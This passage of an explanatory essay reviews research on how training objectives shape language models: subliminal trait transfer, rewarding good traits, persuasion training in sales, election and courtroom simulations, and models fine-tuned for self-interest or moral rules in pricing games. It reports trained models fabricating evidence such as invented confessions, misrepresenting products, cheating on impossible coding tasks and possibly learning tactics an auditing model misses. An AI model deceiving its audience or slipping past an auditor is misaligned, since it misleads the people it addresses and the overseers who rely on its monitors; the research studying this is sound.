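Removing bad examples from the data isn't always enough to prevent this, as Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After checking that the lists contained only numbers, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Misalignment passed from one model to another in the same way, even after they removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

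The explanation lies in the weights. Suppose that a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and that training changes the teacher's by a small amount t. Its outputs on the number lists then change by roughly Jt, where J describes how the outputs depend on the weights. One small step of training the student to match those outputs changes its weights by ηJᵀJt, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

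t · (ηJᵀJt) = η|Jt|²,

which can't be negative. Whatever the lists are about, imitating the teacher moves the student in the teacher's direction or, at worst, sideways. The argument depends on the shared starting point, and the effect indeed mostly disappeared when the two models had different base models.

Developers can't always tell what a model will learn from a corpus by reading it. Suppose a company trains one copy of a model to sell ruthlessly and has it write harmless product descriptions, then trains another copy on those descriptions. The second copy could pick up some of the first one's tendencies, and no filter based on the text would detect them. This risk is much lower when the text comes from an unrelated model, so developers need to know which model wrote their synthetic data as well as what the data contains.

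### Rewarding good traits

Good conduct can also spread to unrelated situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), training with rewards instead of examples. They listed 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. A model wrote difficult conversations that called for these traits in 12 fields, including health, law and business, along with criteria for judging each answer. In one conversation about a business decision, good conduct meant avoiding an irreversible commitment.

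The team replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared it with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. The first model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Its score was statistically significantly higher on 30 tests and significantly lower on three.

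Many of those tests measure honesty or caution, which the training had rewarded directly. A stricter experiment used only conversations about health for the 5 per cent. That model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including these:

| Test (higher is better) | Ordinary training (%) | With rewards for good conduct in health (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible programming tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 |
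| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 |
| Questions about alignment | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| General misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 |

The last difference could easily be due to chance, but the first is large. A model can't learn how to pass or cheat a programming test from conversations about medicine, so it probably learned something general about honesty.

Some of the improvement in the main experiment came with greater caution. The model with the new rewards refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment tests, against 13.2 per cent for the comparison model, and refusals in everyday conversation rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. But refusals don't explain most of the gains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where both models had answered, the model with the new rewards did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests based on real use, although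 by a smaller average of 3.6 points.

A control experiment separated the effect of the reward from that of the text. The researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for good traits improved on seven. The conversations about moral difficulties evidently had little effect by themselves. This counts against the hope that a wide range of human situations will teach a model to care, at least at this stage of training, because what the model learned depended on which answers were rewarded. The result is also encouraging for companies, because they could reward honesty within a commercial task instead of relying on the training text to produce it. But the experiment didn't include a competing reward for profit, so it doesn't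 show how honest a model would remain under one.

The good traits also seemed to last. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, the kind of training that causes emergent misalignment. A model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning lost 36 points on the test of general misalignment, while the model rewarded for good traits lost only 8. Ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided some of the same protection, however.

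## Training models to sell, win votes and persuade

Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good traits, but a company that trains a model to sell may not reward honesty at all. Advertising engineers already do roughly this. *RELATE* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for advertising text in which part of the reward is the conversion rate, the share of people who respond to an advertisement by buying or signing up. Two experiments have examined what else a model learns when researchers train it to win over an audience. In both, other models simulate the audience, and the researchers can check the trained model's claims against a written record of the facts.

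### Learning from the pitch that won

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, for three kinds of competition. In the sales task, a model wrote a one-paragraph pitch for an electronics product based on its Amazon description. In the election task it wrote a short speech from the biography of a candidate for the US Congress, and in the social media task a post about a news article. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The instructions always told the model to stay faithful to its source. (According to Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), the name Moloch comes from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who took it from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and used it for competition that leaves everybody worse off.)

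GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, some of them from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two versions of a message, commented on them and chose one. Customers had to buy one of the two products but never received it, so an invented feature could attract buyers without later disappointing them.

El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and discarded the other. They then trained the model to predict the winning text, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second method, which they call text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the 20 characters said about the two versions. The quantity to minimise is then

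−log p(winning text | product) − Σ log p(comment | product, both versions),

where the sum runs over the 20 comments. A choice reveals only which pitch won, whereas a comment may reveal that a customer liked the colours on offer and found the opening too pushy.

Rejection fine-tuning puts fairly mild pressure on a model. Suppose that a share p of its pitches are misleading, and that a misleading pitch beats an honest one with probability w. Both pitches in a pair are misleading with probability p², and exactly one is with probability 2p(1 − p), so the share of misleading pitches among the winners is

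p² + 2p(1 − p)w.

If 2 per cent of pitches are misleading and they win 60 per cent of the time, they make up 2.4 per cent of the winners. Even if misleading pitches always won, their share would only about double. A model that only copied the winners would therefore change little in one round, though a company could repeat the process many times.

### Small rates and large percentages

To measure success, El and Zou had each trained model compete against its untrained version. Llama won 56.3 per cent of the sales contests after rejection fine-tuning and 55.9 per cent after text feedback. Qwen hardly improved at selling, winning 50.1 and 50.5 per cent of those contests, but it won 57.5 per cent of the social media contests after text feedback. GPT-4o then checked the test messages for five kinds of bad conduct. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged.

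| Conduct | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts (social media) | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
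| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The abstract reports relative changes, which make some of these differences look large. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, an increase of 14 per cent but only about three more pitches in 1,024. Even that increase is doubtful, because it comes entirely from one of GPT-4o's three passes through the pitches. In that pass, GPT-4o flagged 18 pitches from the first version and 28 from the second. In each of the other two, it flagged exactly 26 from each version.

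The increase in Qwen's disinformation on social media is a much stronger result. The rate nearly tripled, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, and all three passes agree closely. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. Rejection fine-tuning alone raised the rate to 3.97 per cent. Copying the winning posts could at most have doubled the rate, so Qwen may have picked up a general habit of giving exact figures. However, the three passes for rejection fine-tuning ranged from 3.2 to 5.0 per cent, so the true rate may be lower.

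Llama's rate of disinformation on social media fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent, while Llama too became more popular with the audience. The two models started far apart and ended up close together after text feedback. Perhaps the training moved both towards the amount of numerical detail this audience liked, which was more than Qwen had been giving and less than Llama had. If so, the effect of the objective depended on where each model started, and the objective had no built-in tendency towards dishonesty.

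The abstract also pairs gains with harms from different training runs. It sets a 6.3 per cent increase in sales, from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, beside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama after text feedback. In the run that produced the sales increase, misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain of 4.9 per cent after text feedback with Qwen's increases of 22.3 per cent in disinformation and 12.5 per cent in populism after rejection fine-tuning. Llama's own increases in the text feedback run were 26.2 and 8.5 per cent, so mixing runs doesn't always exaggerate the harm. Only the social media figures all come from one run. El and Zou's abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has the same pairings. The "increase in sales" is also a margin over an even split in contests where somebody always buys, so it doesn't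 measure whether total sales would grow.

### Checks on the automated judge

People labelled 20 examples of each of the five kinds of conduct. GPT-4o agreed with them on 18 of the 20 examples for four kinds, but on only 16 for encouraging unsafe acts, where it missed four cases that people considered harmful. That is decent accuracy for an automated judge, but a sample of 20 is too small to show whether GPT-4o would reliably detect a change of a few messages in a thousand.

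The questions put to the judge were also narrower than their labels suggest. Disinformation meant adding a number that wasn't in the source, so an invented quotation would not have counted. The populism question covered charged phrases such as "take back", which a candidate could use without saying anything false.

El and Zou then repeated the training with a second audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The rate of bad conduct rose in 13 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its untrained version, compared with 18 when the audience was film characters. Populism and misrepresentation still increased in every case. Llama's misrepresentation after text feedback rose from 2.44 to 3.58 per cent, or about twelve more pitches, and it increased in all three passes. Disinformation in elections stayed the same on average, and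 encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. This second experiment therefore supports the sales result better than the experiment reported in the abstract does.

### What the buyers liked

Simulated customers might prefer pitches that real customers would not, so El and Zou also surveyed people online. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, almost exactly the rate among simulated customers.

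The test treats those 925 choices as independent, though they came from 38 people and concerned only 49 products. If answers about the same product had a correlation of 0.1, the result would fall from 3.8 to about 2.3 standard errors above an even split, which would still be unlikely to happen by chance. But nobody spent any money or found out whether the descriptions were true.

The misrepresentation that GPT-4o detected can explain very little of why the trained pitches sold better. The share of pitches containing it rose by 0.32 percentage points in the simulated sales. If each of those extra pitches won all its contests by misleading, and would have won half of them if honest, the overall win rate would have risen by 0.16 points. It actually rose by 5.9 points.

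Some of it may have been good salesmanship, and some may have been exaggeration too mild for the judge to flag. El and Zou give the example of a sales pitch for a Garmin watch case. The untrained model's pitch didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch described the case as made of "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, as made of silicone, which the product description never mentions. The judge, GPT-4o, was checking for conduct that would probably break American consumer law, and a vague boast like "high-quality materials" doesn't clearly do so.

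Qwen's sales success and misrepresentation also didn't rise together. With the film characters as the audience, rejection fine-tuning didn't help it sell but raised its misrepresentation from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent. With the second audience, it won 57.8 per cent of sales contests after training with text feedback, while misrepresentation stayed at about 1.2 per cent. El and Zou report strong correlations between success and bad conduct in eight of ten cases, but each correlation seems to rest on three data points, the untrained model and its two trained versions. The experiment shows that training on an audience's choices can make a model less accurate, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that the model wins by being less accurate.

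### Prosecutors without an opponent

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, put their models under much greater pressure. They used trials held at the Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence, which makes inventions fairly easy to identify. A Qwen model with 4 or 8 billion weights plays the prosecutor, and a larger Qwen model plays the juror. The prosecutor sees the evidence and the juror doesn't. In each of three rounds the prosecutor makes an argument, and the juror replies with a probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward for the whole game is

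final probability − initial probability + 0.1 × format score,

where the last term only encourages answers in the right layout. The researchers trained on 1,121 cases and tested on 100 others. Some jurors were neutral and started at a probability of 0.5. Others were stubborn, started at 0.1 and had instructions to demand overwhelming evidence.

Over 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the smaller prosecutor's average effect on a stubborn juror rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and the larger one's from 0.37 to 0.86. The maximum possible effect was 0.9, and jurors ended up about 96 per cent sure of guilt on average. Meanwhile, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

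In the second round of a case against two men accused of stealing a sailor's clothes, the trained prosecutor invented two pieces of evidence. One was a confession, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell", and the other was a surveillance video that showed the men in a public house at 8.17 p.m., although the trial took place before such video existed. In a forgery case, another trained prosecutor invented bank records, a recorded confession and an expert on forged documents, and numbered them as if they were on the official list of evidence.

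The researchers had instructed the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, and its briefing listed wrongful convictions among the outcomes a prosecutor should want to avoid. But the reward was not based on honesty or on avoiding wrongful convictions, and the model behaved in line with the reward rather than the instructions.

After training, both prosecutor models also invented far more facts in two tasks they had not trained on, and the larger model's count more than doubled. Wei and colleagues took the tasks from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In one, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house with five known features, such as whether it has a garage. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient who wants more energy. The evidence is limited because both tasks also involve persuasion,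 and the nutrition test had only 28 versions built from the same five facts. The researchers didn't test for the broader misconduct that training on insecure code produces, so it is unknown whether the models also behaved worse when they had nobody to persuade.

### Why fabrication paid

Wei and colleagues classified 42 tactics to find out which ones the reward favoured. They counted 31 as acceptable, including logical argument, storytelling and expert opinion. The other 11 distort the facts or coerce the listener. The two prosecutors then played 8,800 games against the stubborn juror under various instructions, and another model labelled the tactics used.

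A simple comparison would be misleading, because some cases have stronger evidence and some instructions produce better arguments whatever the tactic. The researchers therefore subtracted the effects of the case and of the combination of model and instructions, both from the juror's final belief and from the label for each tactic. If x is 1 when a game contains the tactic and y is the final belief, they measured

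correlation(x − case effect − set-up effect, y − case effect − set-up effect),

with the effects estimated separately for x and y.

Misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest positive correlations with the final belief. Logical argument and anchoring, which uses an early piece of information as a reference point, also had positive correlations. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics. The penalty for departing from the starting model was weak, with a coefficient of 0.01, so under the reinforcement learning formula even a small advantage can outweigh a model's initial habits. Inventing a confession is easier than building a case from an ambiguous arrest, and Wei and colleagues conclude that training could favour whichever effective tactics were easiest for a model.

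The correlations don't prove that each tactic caused the change in belief, since a prosecutor may use several at once. But the rules of the game make it plausible that the tactics had this effect. The researchers told the juror that the prosecutor might leave out evidence but that whatever it revealed was always true, so a juror who believed in an impossible video was following instructions. There was also no defence lawyer to ask where the video came from.

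The stubborn juror increased the incentive further. After training, nearly every game against it contained false information, compared with 73 per cent of games against the neutral one. A juror who demands decisive proof can reward honesty only if such proof exists, and in many old trials it didn't. Telling the juror what to believe may also have been unusually effective because this juror had to answer with a number. The prosecutor in the clothes case announced that the probability of guilt was now over 90 per cent, which a human juror might have found ridiculous.

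Other work suggests that training for persuasion can have better results. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made a model with 3 billion weights significantly more persuasive, partly because its arguments contained more information and were better calibrated. The listener in this study was also a model.

### Losing track of the record

A model that fabricates a claim may be lying, or it may have lost track of what is in the evidence. To investigate, Wei and colleagues showed models 100 fabricated claims from each of three points in training and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. They asked once outside the game and once during it, with the model still acting as prosecutor and the court demanding a truthful answer.

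Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, so they had become cruder. Yet models from later in training were worse than earlier ones at recognising the same fabrications. They also made more mistakes when they answered in role. The reward seems to have encouraged false claims and damaged the models' ability to notice them, at least while they were arguing a case.

Whether a fabrication is a deliberate lie affects how a developer would respond. A method that detects when a model contradicts what it believes could catch deliberate lies, but it would miss a false claim that the model itself would accept as true.

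The researchers therefore tried to restore the skill by training the prosecutors, alongside the usual reward, to separate real evidence from fabrications, including subtle ones in which a single detail had changed. The models became nearly perfect at this but used almost as many misaligned tactics as before. Knowing that a claim is false evidently doesn't stop a model from making it when the reward favours the claim.

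### What the remedies cost

Instructions were the easiest remedy to apply, but their effect was the least durable. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutors a full list of permitted and forbidden tactics, which reduced the use of misaligned tactics by 6 per cent in the smaller model and 14 per cent in the larger before reinforcement learning began. The reduction faded as training went on. In one late game, a prosecutor reminded itself in its private reasoning to make no false claims, then invented a letter to prove that the defendant had made a threat, although the letter showed the victim's side threatening the defendant.

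Good examples helped more at first. The researchers collected 614 games without any misaligned tactics and fine-tuned the prosecutors on them before reinforcement learning. Games played by GPT-5.4 mini cut misaligned tactics by 45 per cent in the smaller model and 16 per cent in the larger, while games played by the prosecutor's own original model cut them by 19 and 27 per cent. Further training for belief alone soon brought the tactics back in both cases, although the models trained on GPT-5.4 mini's games still used them somewhat less than the others.

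Changing the reward had a larger and more lasting effect. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned tactic that an auditing model found in a game. Such a tactic was then worth using only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. The table compares 200 steps of this training with 100 steps of training for belief alone, and gives the smaller model's figure first.

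| Training | Misaligned tactics per game | Average effect on the juror |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for belief alone | Up by more than 25% in both | +76% / +132% |
| With the penalty | −57% / −55% | +27% / +26% |
| With the penalty, after examples by GPT-5.4 mini | −72% / −61% | +31% / +49% |

The penalty made the prosecutors much more honest, and they still became more persuasive than they were at the start. But their gain in persuasiveness was well under half of what unrestricted training had produced. In a competitive market, a company that used the penalty would be at a disadvantage, because a rival that left it out would have a more effective model. The examples by GPT-5.4 mini reduced the loss of persuasiveness, which suggests that the penalised models were held back partly by a lack of good honest arguments. With both the penalty and the examples, these small models reached a balance of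 persuasiveness and honesty similar to that of GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5.

In the same case of the stolen clothes, the smaller prosecutor trained with both remedies relied on the clothes under the bed, the denials to the constable and the locked room, all of which were on the list of evidence. The stubborn juror's belief in guilt rose to 0.35 after the first round and 0.82 after the second.

Coercion fell more than distortion did, perhaps partly because the penalty applied only once per game for each kind of tactic. The first fabricated claim incurred a penalty of 0.3, and the next five added nothing. Penalizing every fabricated claim would remove this exemption, and the auditing model already counts them.

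This kind of penalty can also deter only the tactics that the auditor detects. The same Qwen model played the juror, applied the penalty and measured the results, so a prosecutor could have learned tactics that the model fails to detect. Human reviewers agreed with 95 per cent of its verdicts on 30 games, and with 91 per cent for the six most common tactics. However, they were reviewing verdicts it had already given, which tends to raise agreement. The trade-off looked similar with a DeepSeek model as the juror, which is more reassuring.

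Abdulhai and colleagues had earlier tried a penalty for deception in the house-selling task, and it also reduced sales performance. They measured deception by how much further a buyer's beliefs were from the truth after a conversation than before it. Llama trained with a penalty on this measure had a deception score of 0.11 and a task reward of 0.40, compared with 0.49 and 0.53 for Meta's own assistant version of the model. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations reduced deception less, to 0.25, but left the task reward almost unchanged at 0.52. The results varied a lot between conversations, so the exact trade-off between honesty and sales is uncertain. For a developer who needs only moderately honest sales talk, choosing better training examples may be enough, provided that no later reward for sales undoes the effect.

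The bluntest remedy is for the provider to refuse the training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### When the audience can check

A study of customer service suggests that rewarding a model for serving a business doesn't always make it dishonest. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test that first confirms that a model knows a customer is entitled to something, such as a refund to a card, and then gives it a business reason to tell the customer otherwise. Fine-tuning on honest conversations significantly reduced lying, and none of the rewards that favoured the company clearly increased it. The experiments used few models and modest amounts of data, so they could have missed a small increase.

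Honesty can even be the winning strategy. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents compete for approval in a simulated market for internet memes, where harmful choices can lead to removal. The three least harmful agents took the top three places, and nine of the ten would have earned more without their harmful choices. Nobody trained these agents on the results, but if somebody had, the reward in this market would have favoured restraint.

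The customers in *Moloch's Bargain* and the jurors in the Old Bailey could not penalise a speaker for deceiving them. They judged each message once, without access to the facts, and, unlike a shop's returning customers, never dealt with the speaker again. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they know things that a simulated audience doesn't. Neither team tested a setup in which the audience could discover the truth and the speaker was rewarded for repeat custom.

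A market can also change which models are in use without training any of them. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents were never told what the market paid for and got no feedback, but the population still changed because some agents survived and others didn't. This changed even a trait the market didn't pay for, because it was correlated with one the market did pay for. The only traits involved were the length and accuracy of answers. A firm that tests several models and keeps the best seller selects in the same way, and if that model is also the least scrupulous, the firm will have chosen that trait too.

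### The same reward after different reading

Both training experiments changed the objective but not the earlier training text. They provide good evidence that rewarding a model for success with an audience can make it less truthful, even against instructions. The evidence is very strong for cases where the audience believes everything it hears. The effect isn't specific to commerce. The largest increase in fabrication came from a courtroom task, while the sales task produced some of the smallest absolute changes.

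Pretraining on a wide range of human writing didn't prevent the changes in Qwen and Llama. It is unknown whether different pretraining would have protected them, because no team compared a model pretrained on a broad corpus with one pretrained on a narrow or mostly commercial corpus under the same reward. Qwen and Llama had different starting rates in the social media task, but that difference can't be attributed to pretraining data alone, because the two models also differ in design and post-training.

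The closest evidence is that the prosecutors partly retained what they learned from GPT-5.4 mini's 614 games, but that was fine-tuning on the task itself, just before training with the reward began. Tice and colleagues' four models, which differ only in the text about AI in their training data, would allow a better test. They are about the same size as the larger prosecutor, so a team could train all four for the same 100 steps and count the fabricated claims.

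## Fine-tuning for self-interest or for moral rules in economic games

A model trained on an audience's choices learns whatever that audience rewards. Economists have tried a more direct method, in which they write a formula for an agent's preferences, calculate the choices that agent would make in hundreds of small games, and fine-tune a model on those choices. They can then put a model trained for self-interest and one trained on a moral rule in the same market and compare them.

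### What models prefer before such training

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments, answering with a single letter. Each investment had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures risk, both in per cent. The researchers assumed that a model values an investment at

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where a positive β means that it dislikes risk, and estimated the β that best fitted its choices.

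All twelve models were risk-averse, but β, which measures the strength of that aversion, ranged from about 0.0031 in Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 in Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one investment returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30, and another returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10. With Qwen's β, the first is worth 6.9 and the second 4.6, so Qwen would choose the first. With Ministral's β, the values are −1.4 and 3.6, so Ministral would choose the second. Someone who lets a model invest their savings without mentioning risk gets the model's level of risk aversion by default.

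These preferences were only partly stable. The models reliably favoured an investment with a higher return and a lower risk, and their choices across pairs were rarely inconsistent. But when the two options were identical, most models strongly favoured one position on the list, and adding a clearly worse third option changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested how models treat others using a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. GPT-4o cooperated 97 per cent of the time when it moved first and 98 per cent of the time in response to cooperation, compared with 30 and 31 per cent for people. It did so despite instructions to maximise its points, and changing the stakes hardly affected its choices. Telling it to be purely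 self-interested reduced its first-move cooperation to 66 per cent, but it still always reciprocated cooperation. Two small OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated.

### A selfish formula and a moral one

Let E(x, y) be the average number of points that an agent earns with strategy x against a player with strategy y. The self-interested agent maximises

U = E(x, y),

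where y is its belief about how others play. The moral agent maximises

U = (1 − κ) × E(x, y) + κ × E(x, x).

The second term is what the agent would earn if the other player used the same strategy. It comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5, which gives both terms equal weight.

In one of the games, both players get 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other player gets 34. The agent is equally likely to move first or second. It assumes that 33 per cent of first movers cooperate, and that 28 per cent of second movers cooperate in response to cooperation and 11 per cent in response to defection.

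When the self-interested agent moves second, it always defects, since defecting earns 90 instead of 81 if the first player cooperated and 38 instead of 34 if the first player defected. When it moves first, it cooperates, because the other player is more likely to cooperate after cooperation (28%) than after defection (11%). Cooperating therefore earns 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 on average, while defecting earns 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72.

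The moral agent also opens with cooperation and answers defection with defection. It differs only in how it responds to cooperation:

| Response to cooperation | Average against people | Average against itself | Moral agent's U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 51.2 | 62.0 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate | 49.7 | 81.0 | 65.3 |

Repaying cooperation costs the agent 1.5 points against people, but if everyone did it, everyone would earn 19 points more.

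This rule can favour exploiting a cooperative player, because it gives no weight to the victim's loss as long as each player had the same chance of being the victim. In one version of the dilemma, mutual cooperation earns 45 points each and mutual defection 15, while a lone defector gets 90 and the victim 10. If everyone exploited cooperators, players would average 50 points over the two roles, which is more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. The best strategy under the rule, by a small margin, is therefore to defect first and to cooperate only after the other player has defected. One variant of the moral agent did this. The main version repaid cooperation in only 32 per cent of games with these payoffs, though it always did so in the other five versions of the dilemma.

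### How well the training took hold

The researchers fine-tuned each agent on 400 solved prisoner's dilemmas with the reasoning written out. They chose most of the games so that the right answer would differ from the one an altruist or someone who dislikes inequality would give. After fine-tuning, the self-interested agent never cooperated when it moved second, while the moral agent repaid cooperation 89 per cent of the time.

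In other games, the self-interested agent often acted against its own interest. In a trust game it returned money 55 per cent of the time, though keeping it always paid more. In one version of the ultimatum game it turned down 15 points every time, which left it with 10. It also cooperated in the first round of every prisoner's dilemma, even when defection was the better choice given what it said it expected. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too many games in which opening with cooperation was right.

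Lu and colleagues also asked each agent how likely it would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, to buy a self-driving car that sacrifices its passengers to save 20 pedestrians. The self-interested agent's average answer was 87.5 when its fellow passenger was a coworker and 20 when the passenger was a relative. The moral agent's averages were 67 and 66. The self-interested agent's answers are odd because a purely selfish buyer would reject the car in both cases to avoid being killed. The games never mentioned relatives, so the training must have combined with something the model had already learned to produce the concern for them.

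Training can be far more precise when the test resembles it. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which started with a β of about 0.009, towards targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045. They trained it to match the exact odds that the formula implied for each pair of investments. On new pairs, the two models had a β of 0.000087 and 0.00456. The researchers state that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but the standard errors they report put the estimates about 4 and 3.5 standard errors from the targets, though these misses hardly matter for an investor. They tested these models only on investments, so it is unknown whether a model trained to be a cautious investor would be cautious about anything else.

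Training a model narrowly on bad advice can make it misbehave in other areas, and training it to be selfish might do the same. Lu and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.22 to 0.84 after fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 is best. But they report a single score for "the fine-tuned model", so it is unclear whether the self-interested agent improved.

### Two sellers in one market

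For the pricing test, two copies of an agent sold similar products that cost 1 dollar each to make. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the first seller's sales are

q₁ = 100 × e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1).

The competitive price, at which neither firm gains by changing its price alone, is 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.93. Each firm earns about 22.3 a round if both charge the competitive price and 33.7 if both charge the monopoly price. But the firms, too, are in a prisoner's dilemma, because if both charge 1.93 and one cuts its price to 1.60, that firm earns 40.7 and its rival only 17.1.

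Lu and colleagues used two prompts, which they call collusive and competitive. Both made long-run profit the top priority without mentioning collusion. The collusive prompt warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The competitive prompt encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds of three 300-round runs.

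| Sellers | "Collusive" prompt | "Competitive" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained GPT-4o agents | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two self-interested agents | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two moral agents | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| Self-interested agent facing a moral one | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Moral agent facing a self-interested one | 1.68 | 1.49 |

With the first prompt, the untrained agents set prices 81 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, the self-interested agents 56 per cent and the moral agents 37 per cent. With the second prompt, the self-interested agents charged the competitive price and the moral agents slightly less. At the average prices under the first prompt, an untrained agent would earn about 33.2 a round, a self-interested one 31.1 and a moral one 28.6. Training for self-interest therefore produced sellers that earned less and charged customers less than the original model did.

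### Cooperation at the customer's expense

These results cast doubt on the claim that training for self-interest makes the worst market actor. Cooperation benefits every player in a prisoner's dilemma, but when sellers in a market cooperate with each other, their customers, who are not players, pay higher prices. GPT-4o's tendency to cooperate with any opponent may explain its high prices, though nobody has tested this. By the same logic, customers might get lower prices from sellers like the economics students who defected so often in Frank and colleagues' experiment.

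The low prices of the moral agents are harder to explain. Lu and colleagues consider them consistent with Kantian preferences, but the formula predicts the opposite. If "everyone" means both sellers, an agent that asks what would happen if everyone charged its price should prefer a high one. For a single round of this market, the formula implies

price − cost = 1 / (4 × (1 − (1 + κ)s)),

where s is the share of potential customers that each firm serves. Setting κ to 0 gives the competitive price of 1.47, and setting it to 1 gives the monopoly price of 1.93. At 0.5, the value used in training, the price is about 1.71. The moral agents charged less than that with both prompts, so they can't have been applying the formula to prices. Perhaps they had learned a vaguer idea of fairness that includes customers, or perhaps they simply stuck to an early guess, since they seldom changed a price once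 they had settled on it.

The ranking is also fragile, because there were very few runs (three) and the moral agents' advantage with the second prompt is only 4 cents. When a moral agent faced a self-interested one, the moral agent charged slightly more with both prompts. Such mixed markets deserve more attention. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that real firms use different models, prompts and information, while most studies pair identical agents. The prompt also mattered more than the training. Changing it lowered the untrained agents' price by 31 cents, while moral training lowered the price by 20 cents under the first prompt and 9 under the second.

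### Collusion learned from profit alone

Sellers don't need any human text to learn to keep prices high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed this with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in the same kind of market. Each program keeps a table with an estimate of how much every possible price will earn in the long run, given the prices charged recently. After each round, it updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

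new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ is the weight on future profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes picks one at random to gather information.

The programs started with no information about the market and could not communicate, but they settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. If one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Collusion was weaker with three or four firms but still substantial.

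A self-interested seller has good reason to behave like this. Suppose both firms charge 1.93 until one of them undercuts, after which they charge the competitive price for good. The best single cut earns about 41.2, so keeping the high price pays if

33.7 / (1 − δ) > 41.2 + 22.3δ / (1 − δ),

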